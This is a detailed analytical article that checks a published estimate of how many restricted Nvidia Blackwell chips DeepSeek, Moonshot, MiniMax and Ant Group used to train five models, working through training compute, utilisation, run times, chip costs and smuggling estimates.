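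Ling-3.1-flash is also the model most likely to have inherited weights from an older one. If it did, the rule should count only the tokens Ant Group used after it changed hardware, which could be a small part of the total. The uncertainty about its training data is therefore well over a factor of two. In the per-run set, Ling-3.1-flash accounts for about a sixth of the chips.

### What the rule leaves out

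The formula counts only the operations that involve weights during a single pass over the training text. Real training runs involve more than that, and most of the omissions make the result too low.

#### Attention over long texts

The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens because they do not involve weights. In ordinary attention, however, the computation needed for these comparisons grows with the length of the text for each new token.

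By the rule, V4-Pro should need about a third more operations per token than DeepSeek's previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 37 billion active parameters. But DeepSeek reports that when the text is a million tokens long, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as V3.2. The reduction comes mostly from a form of attention that needs less computation, which the rule doesn't take into account.

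V4-Pro's published design allows a rough estimate of how much computation attention added to its training. Comparing a token with one stored entry and reading that entry takes about 260,000 operations in each of 61 layers, or 16 million in total. In half of the layers, attention covers 1,024 selected entries and the last 128 tokens. In the other half, it covers the last 128 tokens and entries that each merge 128 tokens, of which there are about 250 on average in a text of 64,000 tokens. The average across all layers is nearly 800 entries, which takes about 12 billion operations per token. Computation with the weights takes 98 billion operations per token in the forward pass, so attention adds about 13%, plus the operations used to select the entries.

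DeepSeek introduced this selective form of attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens, and used it for most of the training. The 13% figure is therefore a reasonable guess for much of the run. The final stage, with texts of up to a million tokens, needed more computation per token.

Attention probably adds less computation to K3's training run. Three quarters of the model's attention layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at every earlier token, so their computation per token does not grow with the length of the text. Moonshot lengthened the training texts in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to a million, according to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's notes on the technical report. The amount added depends heavily on how many tokens went into each stage. The AliceAI model used 17.5 trillion tokens in its first stage, with texts of about 8,000 tokens, and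 570 billion in the three later stages, with longer texts. At that split, even doubling the computation per token in the later stages would add only about 3% to the whole run.

#### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Post-training may be a much larger omission. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six, for a total of about eight.

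DeepSeek trained a separate specialist version of V4 for each of several subjects, such as mathematics and coding. It then trained one final model to imitate the specialists, using text that the final model itself had generated. A specialist also processes the text in this last step, so the step takes about ten operations per active parameter for each token. For V4-Pro, a trillion tokens of such training would add about 5% to the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

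Moonshot used a similar method for K3, with nine specialist versions. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that the company created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers where the model can carry out tasks) across training and evaluation. If each sandbox hosted one training attempt of 20,000 tokens, reinforcement learning would add about 7% to the computation for a main run of 20 trillion tokens. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, which is possible for long programming tasks, it would add about a third. These figures are only illustrations, because Moonshot used some of the sandboxes only for evaluation and one attempt may have needed several, but they show that post-training could be too large to ignore.

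#### Repeated work

DeepSeek's training run had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. DeepSeek responded by returning to an earlier saved state and training again from there. The official token count presumably leaves out the discarded training. DeepSeek also used a special training mode after each spike, which took about 20% more time while it was active, but the company describes the extra time over the whole run as negligible. Moonshot reported no loss spikes for K2.

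Developers also repeat some calculations to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but according to 华尔街见闻, K3's training software sometimes discards these results and recalculates them when it needs them. If a developer did this for the entire model, every weight would go through the forward calculation twice, and the 6 in the rule would become an 8. Engineers usually exclude this repeated work when they measure utilisation, which lowers the utilisation figure, so adding the work to the training compute as well would count it twice.

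### Independent estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, does not appear to have published estimates for any of the five runs. 华尔街见闻 assumed that Moonshot had computing resources similar to DeepSeek's. This assumption fits the lower figure for K3, which is the same as V4-Pro's, but it is a journalist's impression, not a calculation.

For comparison, the developers of a South Korean model had 512 B200 chips for about 70 days and designed the model to fit within that limit, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). At the utilisation and peak speed used above for K3, this comes to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly the same as V4-Flash. V4-Pro needed about four times as much, and K3 needed four to nine times as much.

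Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which around $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Epoch AI notes that one company in one year may not be typical, and has since made a similar comparison for MiniMax, using figures the company disclosed when it went public. If DeepSeek divided its computing the same way as OpenAI, the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its two V4 models would be about a tenth of what it used for research and development over the period.

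## How training compute becomes a number of chips

To get from training compute to a number of chips, DePue divides by the amount of arithmetic that one chip can do during the run:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × run time)

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if its cores never had to wait. In practice, they often wait for data from memory, for results from other chips or for a slower step to finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chip achieves. Unemployment Labs assumes 35% utilisation. It also assumes a run time of six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two to three months for every other model.

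If a Blackwell chip has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 35% of that peak, it performs about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 6.8 × 10¹⁹ per day. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one chip about 143,000 days. About 2,400 chips could do the same work in 60 days, and about 1,600 could do it in 90.

### Which peak speed DePue used

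A Blackwell chip has several peak speeds because it can multiply short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones. Halving the length of the numbers from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak speed.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (operations per second) | 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ |
| B200, B300 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| GB200, GB300 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

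Nvidia often advertises numbers twice as high as these. The higher numbers apply only when half of the weights are zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip the zeros. Developers do not normally train language models that way.

The published estimate for V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 chips. With the 8-bit peak and the same 35%, the formula gives about 800 to 1,200, so DePue must have used the 16-bit peak or something close to it.

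The lower ends of the two ranges still differ, with the formula giving 1,600 chips and DePue giving 2,000. At the speed assumed above, 2,000 chips would finish training in 71 days and 2,500 in 57. DePue may have had eight to ten weeks in mind for this model and rounded that to "two to three months". V4-Pro's fingerprint also points to the GB200 or GB300, whose slightly higher peak speed would lower the calculated range to about 1,400 to 2,100 chips.

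The calculation uses the chip's 16-bit peak speed, although DeepSeek trains its models in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Either peak gives the same number of chips if utilisation is measured against that peak, because only the product of the two affects the answer. For example, a chip that runs at 35% of its 16-bit peak runs at 17.5% of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak would give the wrong number of chips.

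Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't double the speed of a real run either. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests of Meta's Llama 3 405B on up to 2,304 H100 chips. The runs reached about 54% of the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and 43% of the doubled peak in 8-bit, which makes the 8-bit run about 1.6 times as fast. For the smaller Llama 3 70B on 2,048 chips, the reported figures imply that the 8-bit run was only 1.3 times as fast. Shorter numbers speed up the large multiplications, but other steps take nearly as long as before. A developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training could therefore expect to save roughly a quarter to a third of the chips.

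### Where V4-Flash does not fit

The same inputs give the following results for the models whose training compute can be determined without working backward from the chip estimate.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Run time | Chips by the formula | Published best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6–8 weeks | 650–870 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 60–90 days | 1,600–2,400 | 2,000–2,500 |
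| Kimi K3, 15.5 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 60–90 days | 1,600–2,400 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Kimi K3, 33 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 60–90 days | 3,400–5,100 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3.2–4.0 × 10²⁴ | 60–90 days | 520–990 | 500–600 |

The whole published range for V4-Flash lies above the calculated one, although its training compute is as well documented as V4-Pro's. The midpoint of DePue's range, in chip-days, is 2.8 times as high for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash, but V4-Pro needed 3.9 times as much computation. The V4-Flash estimate must include something specific to that model, because a different peak speed or a lower utilisation for all models would shift V4-Pro by the same proportion.

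Extra computation is unlikely to explain the difference. The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which could add proportionally more computation in a small model. But they add only about 13% for V4-Pro, and they would have to add more than half for V4-Flash to account for the difference.

A run shorter than the stated six to eight weeks would explain it. At 35% utilisation, 1,500 chips would finish training V4-Flash in about three and a half weeks, and 1,000 chips in about five. With 4,500 chips, the upper limit of DePue's wide range for this model, training would take eight days. That limit makes most sense if DePue thought a very short run was possible, and the best estimate may also assume a shorter run.

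The other possibility is that utilisation was lower, between 20% and 23% if the run did take six to eight weeks. Communication between chips is a reason to expect lower utilisation for V4-Flash than for V4-Pro. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are spread over many chips, and each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro's chips can transfer this data without slowing their computation as long as they perform no more than 6.1 trillion operations per second for each gigabyte per second of bandwidth. The limit is lower for models with narrower layers, and V4-Flash's layers are presumably narrower than V4-Pro's.

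GB200 and GB300 chips usually come in racks of 72, all connected by very fast links, so V4-Pro's traffic can stay below the limit inside a rack. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which companies usually install in servers of eight, and traffic between those servers uses a much slower network. The slower network could justify a lower utilisation for V4-Flash, but the published estimate for MiniMax-M3, which matches the same class of chip, includes no such allowance.

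Whatever the reason, the inputs that Unemployment Labs states would lower the middle estimate for V4-Flash from 1,250 chips to about 760.

### The check against DeepSeek-V3

Unemployment Labs tested the method on DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which fits the 2,048 that DeepSeek had disclosed. But the 35% may well have come from V3, in which case the match is not strong confirmation of the method.

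DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the figures needed to calculate utilisation. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s.

Operations needed: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴

Operations possible at the 16-bit peak: 2.664 million × 3,600 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 9.48 × 10²⁴

Utilisation: 3.29 ÷ 9.48 ≈ 35%

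If DePue took the 35% from this run, the formula has to return almost exactly the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported. It gives 2.64 million. In that case, the comparison can test only how DePue divided the hours between chips and days, and the split for V3 was already public. With 2,048 chips, 2.664 million chip-hours take 54 days.

DePue also seems to have used a different run time for the check than for most of the new models. Six to eight weeks gives about 1,960 to 2,620 chips, which matches the published 2,000 to 2,500 after rounding. Two to three months would have given 1,200 to 1,800, a range that excludes the disclosed 2,048. DePue probably chose the shorter period because it was known to be about right, which is reasonable. But nobody knows the right period for Kimi K3 or MiniMax-M3.

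The check rules out some large errors. If DePue had used V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead of its active parameters, the result would have been 18 times too high. Using the 8-bit peak with 35% utilization would have given about half the true number.

Taking utilisation from a real run also helps offset errors in the rule's count of operations. If attention made V3's chips perform 10% more operations than the rule counts, their true utilisation would have been about 38%. Using the rule with 35% would still give the right number of chip-hours, because the two errors cancel. They would also roughly cancel for another model built and trained in the same way, but this is less certain for the V4 models, which have a new form of attention and ran on new hardware.

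DeepSeek's number of chip-hours may be slightly low for this purpose. The company reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly 2.664 million. DeepSeek therefore seems to have multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens, which would leave out any time the cluster stood idle. The number also excludes the later stages of training. DeepSeek's total is 2.788 million chip-hours, about 5% more, which the policy analyst Gregory C. Allen cites in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. If the extra hours are counted as part of the run, utilisation drops to 33%.

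Meta's Llama 3 405B is probably an independent check on DePue's assumption of 35% utilisation. Patel and Nishball report that Meta trained the model on about 16,000 H100 chips at 41% utilisation, which fell to 38% when the company lengthened the training texts. Assuming 35% for the main part of that run would have overestimated the number of chips by 17%, so 35% is a sensible guess for Hopper chips.

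### Is 35% right for Blackwell?

Utilisation is often poor at first on a new generation of chips, because engineers have to rewrite software they tuned for the old one. On H100s, for example, utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 through better software alone, in Patel and Nishball's tests with the older model GPT-3.

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200 chips. The copper connections inside the rack often failed, and the tools for finding such faults were poor. Patel and Nishball expected big improvements by the end of the year. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, so it probably trained the model while these improvements were being made.

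Nvidia has since measured how fast Blackwell chips train DeepSeek-V3 itself. *Nvidia Blackwell GB300 Sets MoE Pre-Training Record with DeepSeek-v3*, a summary of the company's announcement, gives a speed of 1,648 trillion operations per second for each GB300. According to the summary, this is 50% faster than in tests from November 2025 and nearly three times as fast as the GB200. The November 2025 and GB200 speeds in the table below are calculated from these ratios.

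| Chip and training run | Speed per chip (operations per second) | Share of 16-bit peak | Chips for V4-Pro at this speed, 60–90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, DeepSeek-V3, full run | 0.34 × 10¹⁵ | 35% | 3,600–5,500 |
| GB200, DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | about 0.55–0.6 × 10¹⁵ | 22–24% | 2,100–3,400 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3, November 2025 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 44% | 1,100–1,700 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3, later record | 1.65 × 10¹⁵ | 66% | 760–1,100 |

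DePue's 35% lies between the GB200 result and the first GB300 result. V4-Pro's fingerprint cannot distinguish the two chips, so the choice between them alone could change the estimate by a factor of two.

DeepSeek is unlikely to have matched Nvidia's record. Nvidia used only 256 chips and made 38 major improvements to the system, some after DeepSeek had finished training V4-Pro. Nvidia made the router's code five times as fast by merging small steps and using less precise numbers. It also switched the inputs of attention's large multiplications to 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek is good at this kind of work, but it would have had to do much of it alone and earlier than Nvidia did.

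Larger clusters also lose some speed. When Patel and Nishball compared runs of Llama 3 70B in 8-bit arithmetic, utilisation fell from 38.1% on 64 H100s to 35.5% on 2,048. Benchmarks don't include the days that real runs lose to broken hardware.

A utilisation of 35% is therefore a fair central guess for a run in late 2025 or early 2026, though anything from about 20% to 50% is quite possible. A somewhat higher figure would be reasonable for Kimi K3 and Ling-3.1-flash, which came out three and six months after V4-Pro, because the software had more time to mature. Unemployment Labs uses 35% for all five models.

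### How long the runs took

Run time is harder to check because each company chooses it. A company with half the chips can train the same model in about twice the time.

The known cases support a period of about two months. V3 took 54 days, and the South Korean developers of A.X K2 had their 512 B200 chips for about 70 days. Much longer runs are possible, but a developer who waits six months for a model risks releasing it after competitors have released better ones. If Patel and Nishball were right that no large run on GB200 racks had finished by 20 August 2025, DeepSeek had at most about eight months before V4-Pro's release, unless its run was already under way. It also needed part of that time for post-training. A six-month run at 35% would have required only about 800 chips.

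Ant Group published Ling-3.1-flash only two months after Ling-3.0-flash, which suggests a shorter training run. DePue's estimate of 1,100 to 1,650 chips corresponds to 99,000 chip-days. If Ant Group started the run only after publishing the older model and finished in 45 days, it would have needed 2,200 chips for that much work. But companies often train the next model before they release the current one, and Ling-3.1-flash may have needed less computation than DePue assumed.

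### What would raise Kimi K3 to 4,500 chips

Antipov reports about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, while the per-run set gives 2,000 to 3,000. The table starts from the per-run set's assumptions, with 75 days (the middle of two to three months) and about 20 trillion training tokens (the number that fits DePue's estimate). These assumptions give 2,400 chips. Each row changes only one assumption from this starting point.

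| Assumption | Starting value | Plausible range | Chips for Kimi K3 | Value that gives 4,500 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 35% | 20–50% | 4,200–1,700 | 19% |
| Run time | 75 days | 45–120 days | 4,000–1,500 | 40 days |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 15.5–33 trillion | 1,900–4,000 | 37.5 trillion |
| 16-bit peak speed | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 2.25–2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2,400–2,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

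Run time and utilisation affect the estimated number of chips most. Run time can change it by a factor of about 2.7 and utilisation by a factor of 2.5, while the uncertainty about Moonshot's training data can change it by a factor of about two. DePue used the chip's peak 16-bit speed, and the exact value of that peak hardly matters.

No single change within these ranges reaches 4,500, so at least two assumptions probably differ between the two sets of figures. V4-Pro's training compute is known, so Antipov's figure of about 3,000 chips for that model helps to narrow them down. In a 75-day run, 3,000 chips would supply that compute at 22% utilisation. If K3 also ran for 75 days at 22% and trained on about 23 trillion tokens, it needed about 4,500 chips. Keeping utilisation at 35% and shortening both runs to about seven weeks gives nearly the same two chip counts.

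The first combination has some independent support. Its utilisation of 22% is close to what Nvidia's comparison implies for the GB200. It would also explain the puzzling figure for V4-Flash, since it gives about 1,040 to 1,390 chips over six to eight weeks, within the published range of 1,000 to 1,500. DePue may have used a slower chip speed for V4-Flash in one version of the table and for more models in another. This is a guess, and MiniMax-M3 is evidence against it, because at 22% even the lower estimate of its compute would require more than 800 chips.

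### The ranges around the best estimates

DePue's ranges are wide enough to cover errors in both utilisation and run time. The range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000 chips. Training at 20% utilisation for six weeks would need about 5,900 chips, and training at 55% for four months would need about 760. Both combinations are possible but unlikely, so the range seems about right for a model with known training compute.

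By the same standard, the K3 range's upper limit of 8,000 chips is too low. With 20% utilisation, a six-week run and 33 trillion tokens, K3 would require about 12,600. All three factors are unlikely to raise the chip count together, but the upper limit for V4-Pro already depends on two of them doing so.

V4-Flash has the widest range of the five in proportional terms, with an upper limit 18 times the lower one. This is surprising because DeepSeek published the model's size and token count, but DePue may have been especially unsure how long the training run took. Developers have more choice over how long to spend training a small model. DeepSeek could have trained V4-Flash on a few hundred chips over several months, or on a large borrowed cluster for two weeks.

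## What the total of 12,000 counts and how large it is

The best estimates in the per-run table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. The low ends of the table's wider ranges add up to 2,600 and the high ends to 27,000. Antipov reports a total of about 12,000, with a narrower range of 7,000 to 22,000.

### Why the total has a narrower range

The five runs would need 27,000 chips in total only if every run were at the top of its range. If each run has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper limit and the errors are independent, the chance that all five exceed their limits is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. Usually, an estimate that is too low for one model will partly offset one that is too high for another.

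Errors with a common cause don't cancel out when the estimates are added. If DePue overestimated how efficiently Blackwell chips run, all five estimates are too low, and adding more runs wouldn't correct that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China, faced the same problem when adding its estimates for three periods of 2025. It notes that treating their errors as independent would make the range for the year artificially narrow, so it includes an error that affects all three periods at once.

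The estimates for the five training runs contain both independent and shared errors. How long DeepSeek spent on V4-Flash is weak evidence of how long Ant Group spent on Ling-3.1-flash, and a wrong guess about Moonshot's training data does not affect the estimates for DeepSeek. Errors in utilisation are largely shared, because the developers were all using a new generation of chips with immature software and DePue assumed 35% for every run. The rule for training compute also leaves out much the same work each time.

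The table shows how much this matters. The three calculated rows are based on the ranges in the per-run table. Each is treated as a 90% range, and each estimate is assumed to be as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor.

| Errors in the five estimates | Range for the total | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5,600–18,700 | 3.3 |
| Utilisation shared (20–50%), the rest independent | 4,800–20,200 | 4.2 |
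| All shared | 2,600–27,000 | 10.4 |
| Range reported by Antipov | 7,000–22,000 | 3.1 |

The reported range is about as narrow as it would be if the five runs had independent errors. Unless DePue used narrower ranges for the individual runs in that version of the estimate, the range for the total is too narrow. If the runs share an error in utilisation, the range should be more like 6,000 to 25,000, around a central estimate of 12,000.

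If the errors are independent, the calculation also gives a central total of about 10,000, which is more than the 9,250 at the top of the summed best estimates. This is because each run could have used thousands more chips than its best estimate, but only hundreds or a couple of thousand fewer. Epoch AI found a similar upward shift when it combined two skewed estimates of smuggling. The way DePue added up the runs may therefore explain some of the gap between the per-run table and the total of 12,000, but it can't explain the higher individual figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

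### Chips per run, distinct chips and chip-months

Adding up the chips each run needs can count the same chip more than once, because one chip can work on several runs. If two runs each need 2,000 chips for three months, the sum is 4,000 chips, but the same 2,000 chips could do both runs in six months.

| Arrangement | Sum of chips per run | Distinct chips | Most chips in use at once | Chip-months |
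|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, one run after the other | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Two clusters, both runs at once | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Two clusters, one run after the other | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |

DeepSeek is the only company with two runs in the total, so its chips are the most likely to have been counted twice. But V4-Flash matches a chip with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matches one with 152. If DeepSeek trained each model on the kind of chip that initialised it, the two runs shared no chips, and DeepSeek used 3,000 to 4,000 distinct chips by the per-run estimates.

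The total could still count some chips more than once if different companies rented the same cluster at different times. V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match one class of chip, and V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Ling-3.1-flash match the other, the GB200 or GB300. The last three models came out in April, July and October, and DePue assumes that each run took two to three months, so one cluster could in principle have trained all three.

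If the runs shared chips as much as possible, the number of distinct chips would be the size of the largest run in each class. In the per-run set, that is 1,000 to 1,500 chips for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 3,000 for K3, for a total of 3,000 to 4,500, which is less than half of the sum. No public evidence appears to link any two of the four companies to the same cluster, so the true number is probably much closer to the sum. But some suppliers do rent to several Chinese customers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how the Singaporean company Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

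The number of chips in use at once was probably also well below the total. If each company finished its main training run about two months before releasing the model, the busiest period was early 2026, when DeepSeek was training both V4 models and MiniMax may have been starting M3. Those three runs needed 3,500 to 4,600 chips in the per-run set. The other four runs would have ended by the time Ant Group trained Ling-3.1-flash.

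Chip-months measure how much the companies used the chips, and they are easier to estimate because the length of the run drops out. At 35% utilisation, the per-run estimates correspond to roughly these amounts:

| Training run | Chip-months |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,800 |
| Kimi K3 | 6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1,400 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 3,300 |
| All five | 17,500 |

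About 1,460 chips working for a full year would provide 17,500 chip-months. The run times behind the total of 12,000 chips are unknown, so converting it to chip-months is less reliable. If those runs lasted two to three months, they used 24,000 to 36,000 chip-months. If DePue instead reached 12,000 by assuming shorter runs, the companies would still have used about 17,500 chip-months, and the higher total would not mean more computing.

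### What the total leaves out

The total covers only the main training runs of five finished models. Developers also need chips for experiments, abandoned runs, post-training and answering users' requests, though they can do some of this work on the training cluster before and after the main run. The total therefore doesn't show how many restricted chips the four companies had.

A company can have many more chips than it uses for one training run. DeepSeek trained its previous-generation model, V3, on 2,048 chips. Silicon Wire's *DeepSeek V3.2* repeats an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, 24 times as many. This is a second-hand account of an outside estimate, so it would be a mistake to multiply 12,000 by 24. But even if the estimate is several times too high, the V3 run used only a small part of DeepSeek's hardware.

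Serving users can take as many chips as training. Ferreira reports that Moonshot soon ran out of capacity to run K3 and put new subscriptions on a waiting list. The company recommends at least 64 of Nvidia's H20 chips, a weaker type made for the Chinese market, for each installation of K3.

However, companies don't need restricted chips to serve their models. Tech Buzz China estimated that 16,000 Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, would give DeepSeek a realistic capacity of 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens per day. It counts one B300 as equivalent to roughly three to five Ascends for serving models, so 16,000 Ascends would do the work of about 3,200 to 5,300 B300s. That is at least as many Blackwell chips as DeepSeek needed to train both V4 models in the per-run set. If DeepSeek serves its users on Huawei hardware, it can keep its Blackwell chips for training.

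### What the chips would cost

Unemployment Labs assumes a price of about $70,000 per chip, which it derived from a Wall Street Journal report about ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems containing some 36,000 chips in Malaysia. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan went ahead.

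$2.5 billion ÷ 36,000 chips ≈ $69,400 per chip

36,000 chips ÷ 500 systems = 72 chips per system

Nvidia puts 72 GPUs in one GB300 rack, so each system in the plan was probably a full rack costing about $5 million. The $70,000 is one GPU's share of that cost, which includes the rack's central processors and the links between its chips. This makes it a sensible price for estimating the cost of a cluster, but it is not the price of a bare chip.

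V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the B200 or B300, which companies usually buy in servers of eight, which may be cheaper per chip. Nanos and colleagues found that servers in trade data for Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average in 2026, or about $44,000 to $56,000 per chip at eight chips per server. The data include ordinary servers without AI chips, which are much cheaper, so the AI servers probably cost more than the average.

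| Chips | At $50,000 each | At $70,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 6,600–9,250 (sum of the per-run best estimates) | $330–460 million | $460–650 million |
| 12,000 (Antipov's total) | $600 million | $840 million |
| 7,000–22,000 (range of that total) | $350 million–1.1 billion | $490 million–1.5 billion |

"More than half a billion dollars" is therefore a fair description of the per-run set's cost at $70,000 per chip. It would also fit 12,000 chips at about $50,000 each. A company that bought smuggled chips probably paid more, since Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

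All of these amounts are for buying the hardware, which the five runs used for only a few months. If a chip costs $70,000 and lasts four years, each month of use accounts for about $1,460 of its price, and 17,500 chip-months account for about $26 million. Renting would cost more than that, because the price would also have to cover electricity, staff and the owner's profit, but it would still cost far less than buying the clusters.

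#### Did the companies spend billions?

Unemployment Labs also writes that the companies' total spending on export-controlled chips is "likely in the billions of dollars". This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the five training runs. At $70,000 per chip, even $2 billion would buy about 28,600 chips, three to four times the sum of the per-run estimates.

The claim can be tested using Epoch AI's finding that final training runs took up about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If the same was true of these four companies, 17,500 chip-months of final runs would mean 175,000 chip-months of research in total, enough to keep about 14,600 chips busy for a year. Those chips would cost $1.0 billion. The same calculation starting from 12,000 chips used for two and a half months gives 25,000 chips and $1.75 billion. Both results leave out the chips that serve users, but they assume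 that the companies did all their research on Blackwell.

The claim is easier to defend because it covers all export-controlled chips, which include much of the Hopper generation. SemiAnalysis estimates, in a figure Silicon Wire repeats, that DeepSeek invested more than $500 million in Nvidia hardware before it adopted Blackwell. If the other three companies had invested similar amounts, the four would already have reached $2 billion. But MiniMax and Ant Group needed fewer chips for their runs here, and any of the four may have rented much of its hardware. "Billions" is a reasonable guess at the value of the restricted chips they have used, but a less certain guess at what they have spent.

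### How 12,000 compares with other estimates

ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have three times as many Blackwell chips as the reported total for all five runs, and about four to five and a half times as many as the per-run estimates. The cluster was far from complete when the news came out. Reuters reported on 12 March 2026 that Aolani was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, equivalent to only about 1,400 chips at $70,000 each.

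Wider estimates use different units, so they must be converted to compare them with 12,000 chips. The most useful common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI measures it by 8-bit speed and appears to count a B200 as about 2.5 H100s. For example, in its entry for servers allegedly diverted from the US manufacturer Supermicro, Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, as 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the other 40,000 chips count as one each, the B200s account for 101,000, or about 2.5 each. On this scale, 12,000 Blackwell chips are about 30,000 H100-equivalents, and the range of 7,000 to 22,000 chips becomes 17,500 to 55,000.

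#### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods, which gave about 530,000 and 700,000. For the first, it added up alleged smuggling cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. It assumed that the authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of the total. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each sold.

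The 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total of roughly two million. That total measures computing power, not the number of chips, and includes legal imports and Chinese-made processors as well as smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 466,000 chips were smuggled.

About 280,000 of those chips arrived in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks roughly half were Blackwells. That would put about 140,000 Blackwell chips in China by the end of the year, nearly 12 times the reported total for the five runs. If Epoch AI is about right, smuggling could easily have supplied all five runs. But the estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres, and some or all of the 12,000 may be there.

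#### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis measures chips by the electricity they need. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US rules. Patel and colleagues do not say when the chips arrived or how many belonged to each generation.

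Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. That is too little if the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the server. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip, and a rack of 72 GB200s draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 per chip.

If all were Hopper: 1.5 million kW ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 1.2 million chips ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents

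If all were Blackwell: 1.5 million kW ÷ 1.8 kW ≈ 830,000 chips ≈ 2.1 million H100-equivalents

By the same measure, 12,000 Blackwell chips need about 22 megawatts, or 1.4% of 1.5 gigawatts.

SemiAnalysis's figure is two to three times Epoch AI's central estimate, but it came out almost a year after the period that Epoch AI covers, and smuggling may have grown a lot in that time. Nanos and colleagues support the SemiAnalysis figure with trade statistics. China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan does with China. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public trade data at about $11 billion or more for 2026. At $70,000 per chip, that would buy about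 157,000 Blackwell chips, but some of the servers in such data are ordinary ones that need no licence.

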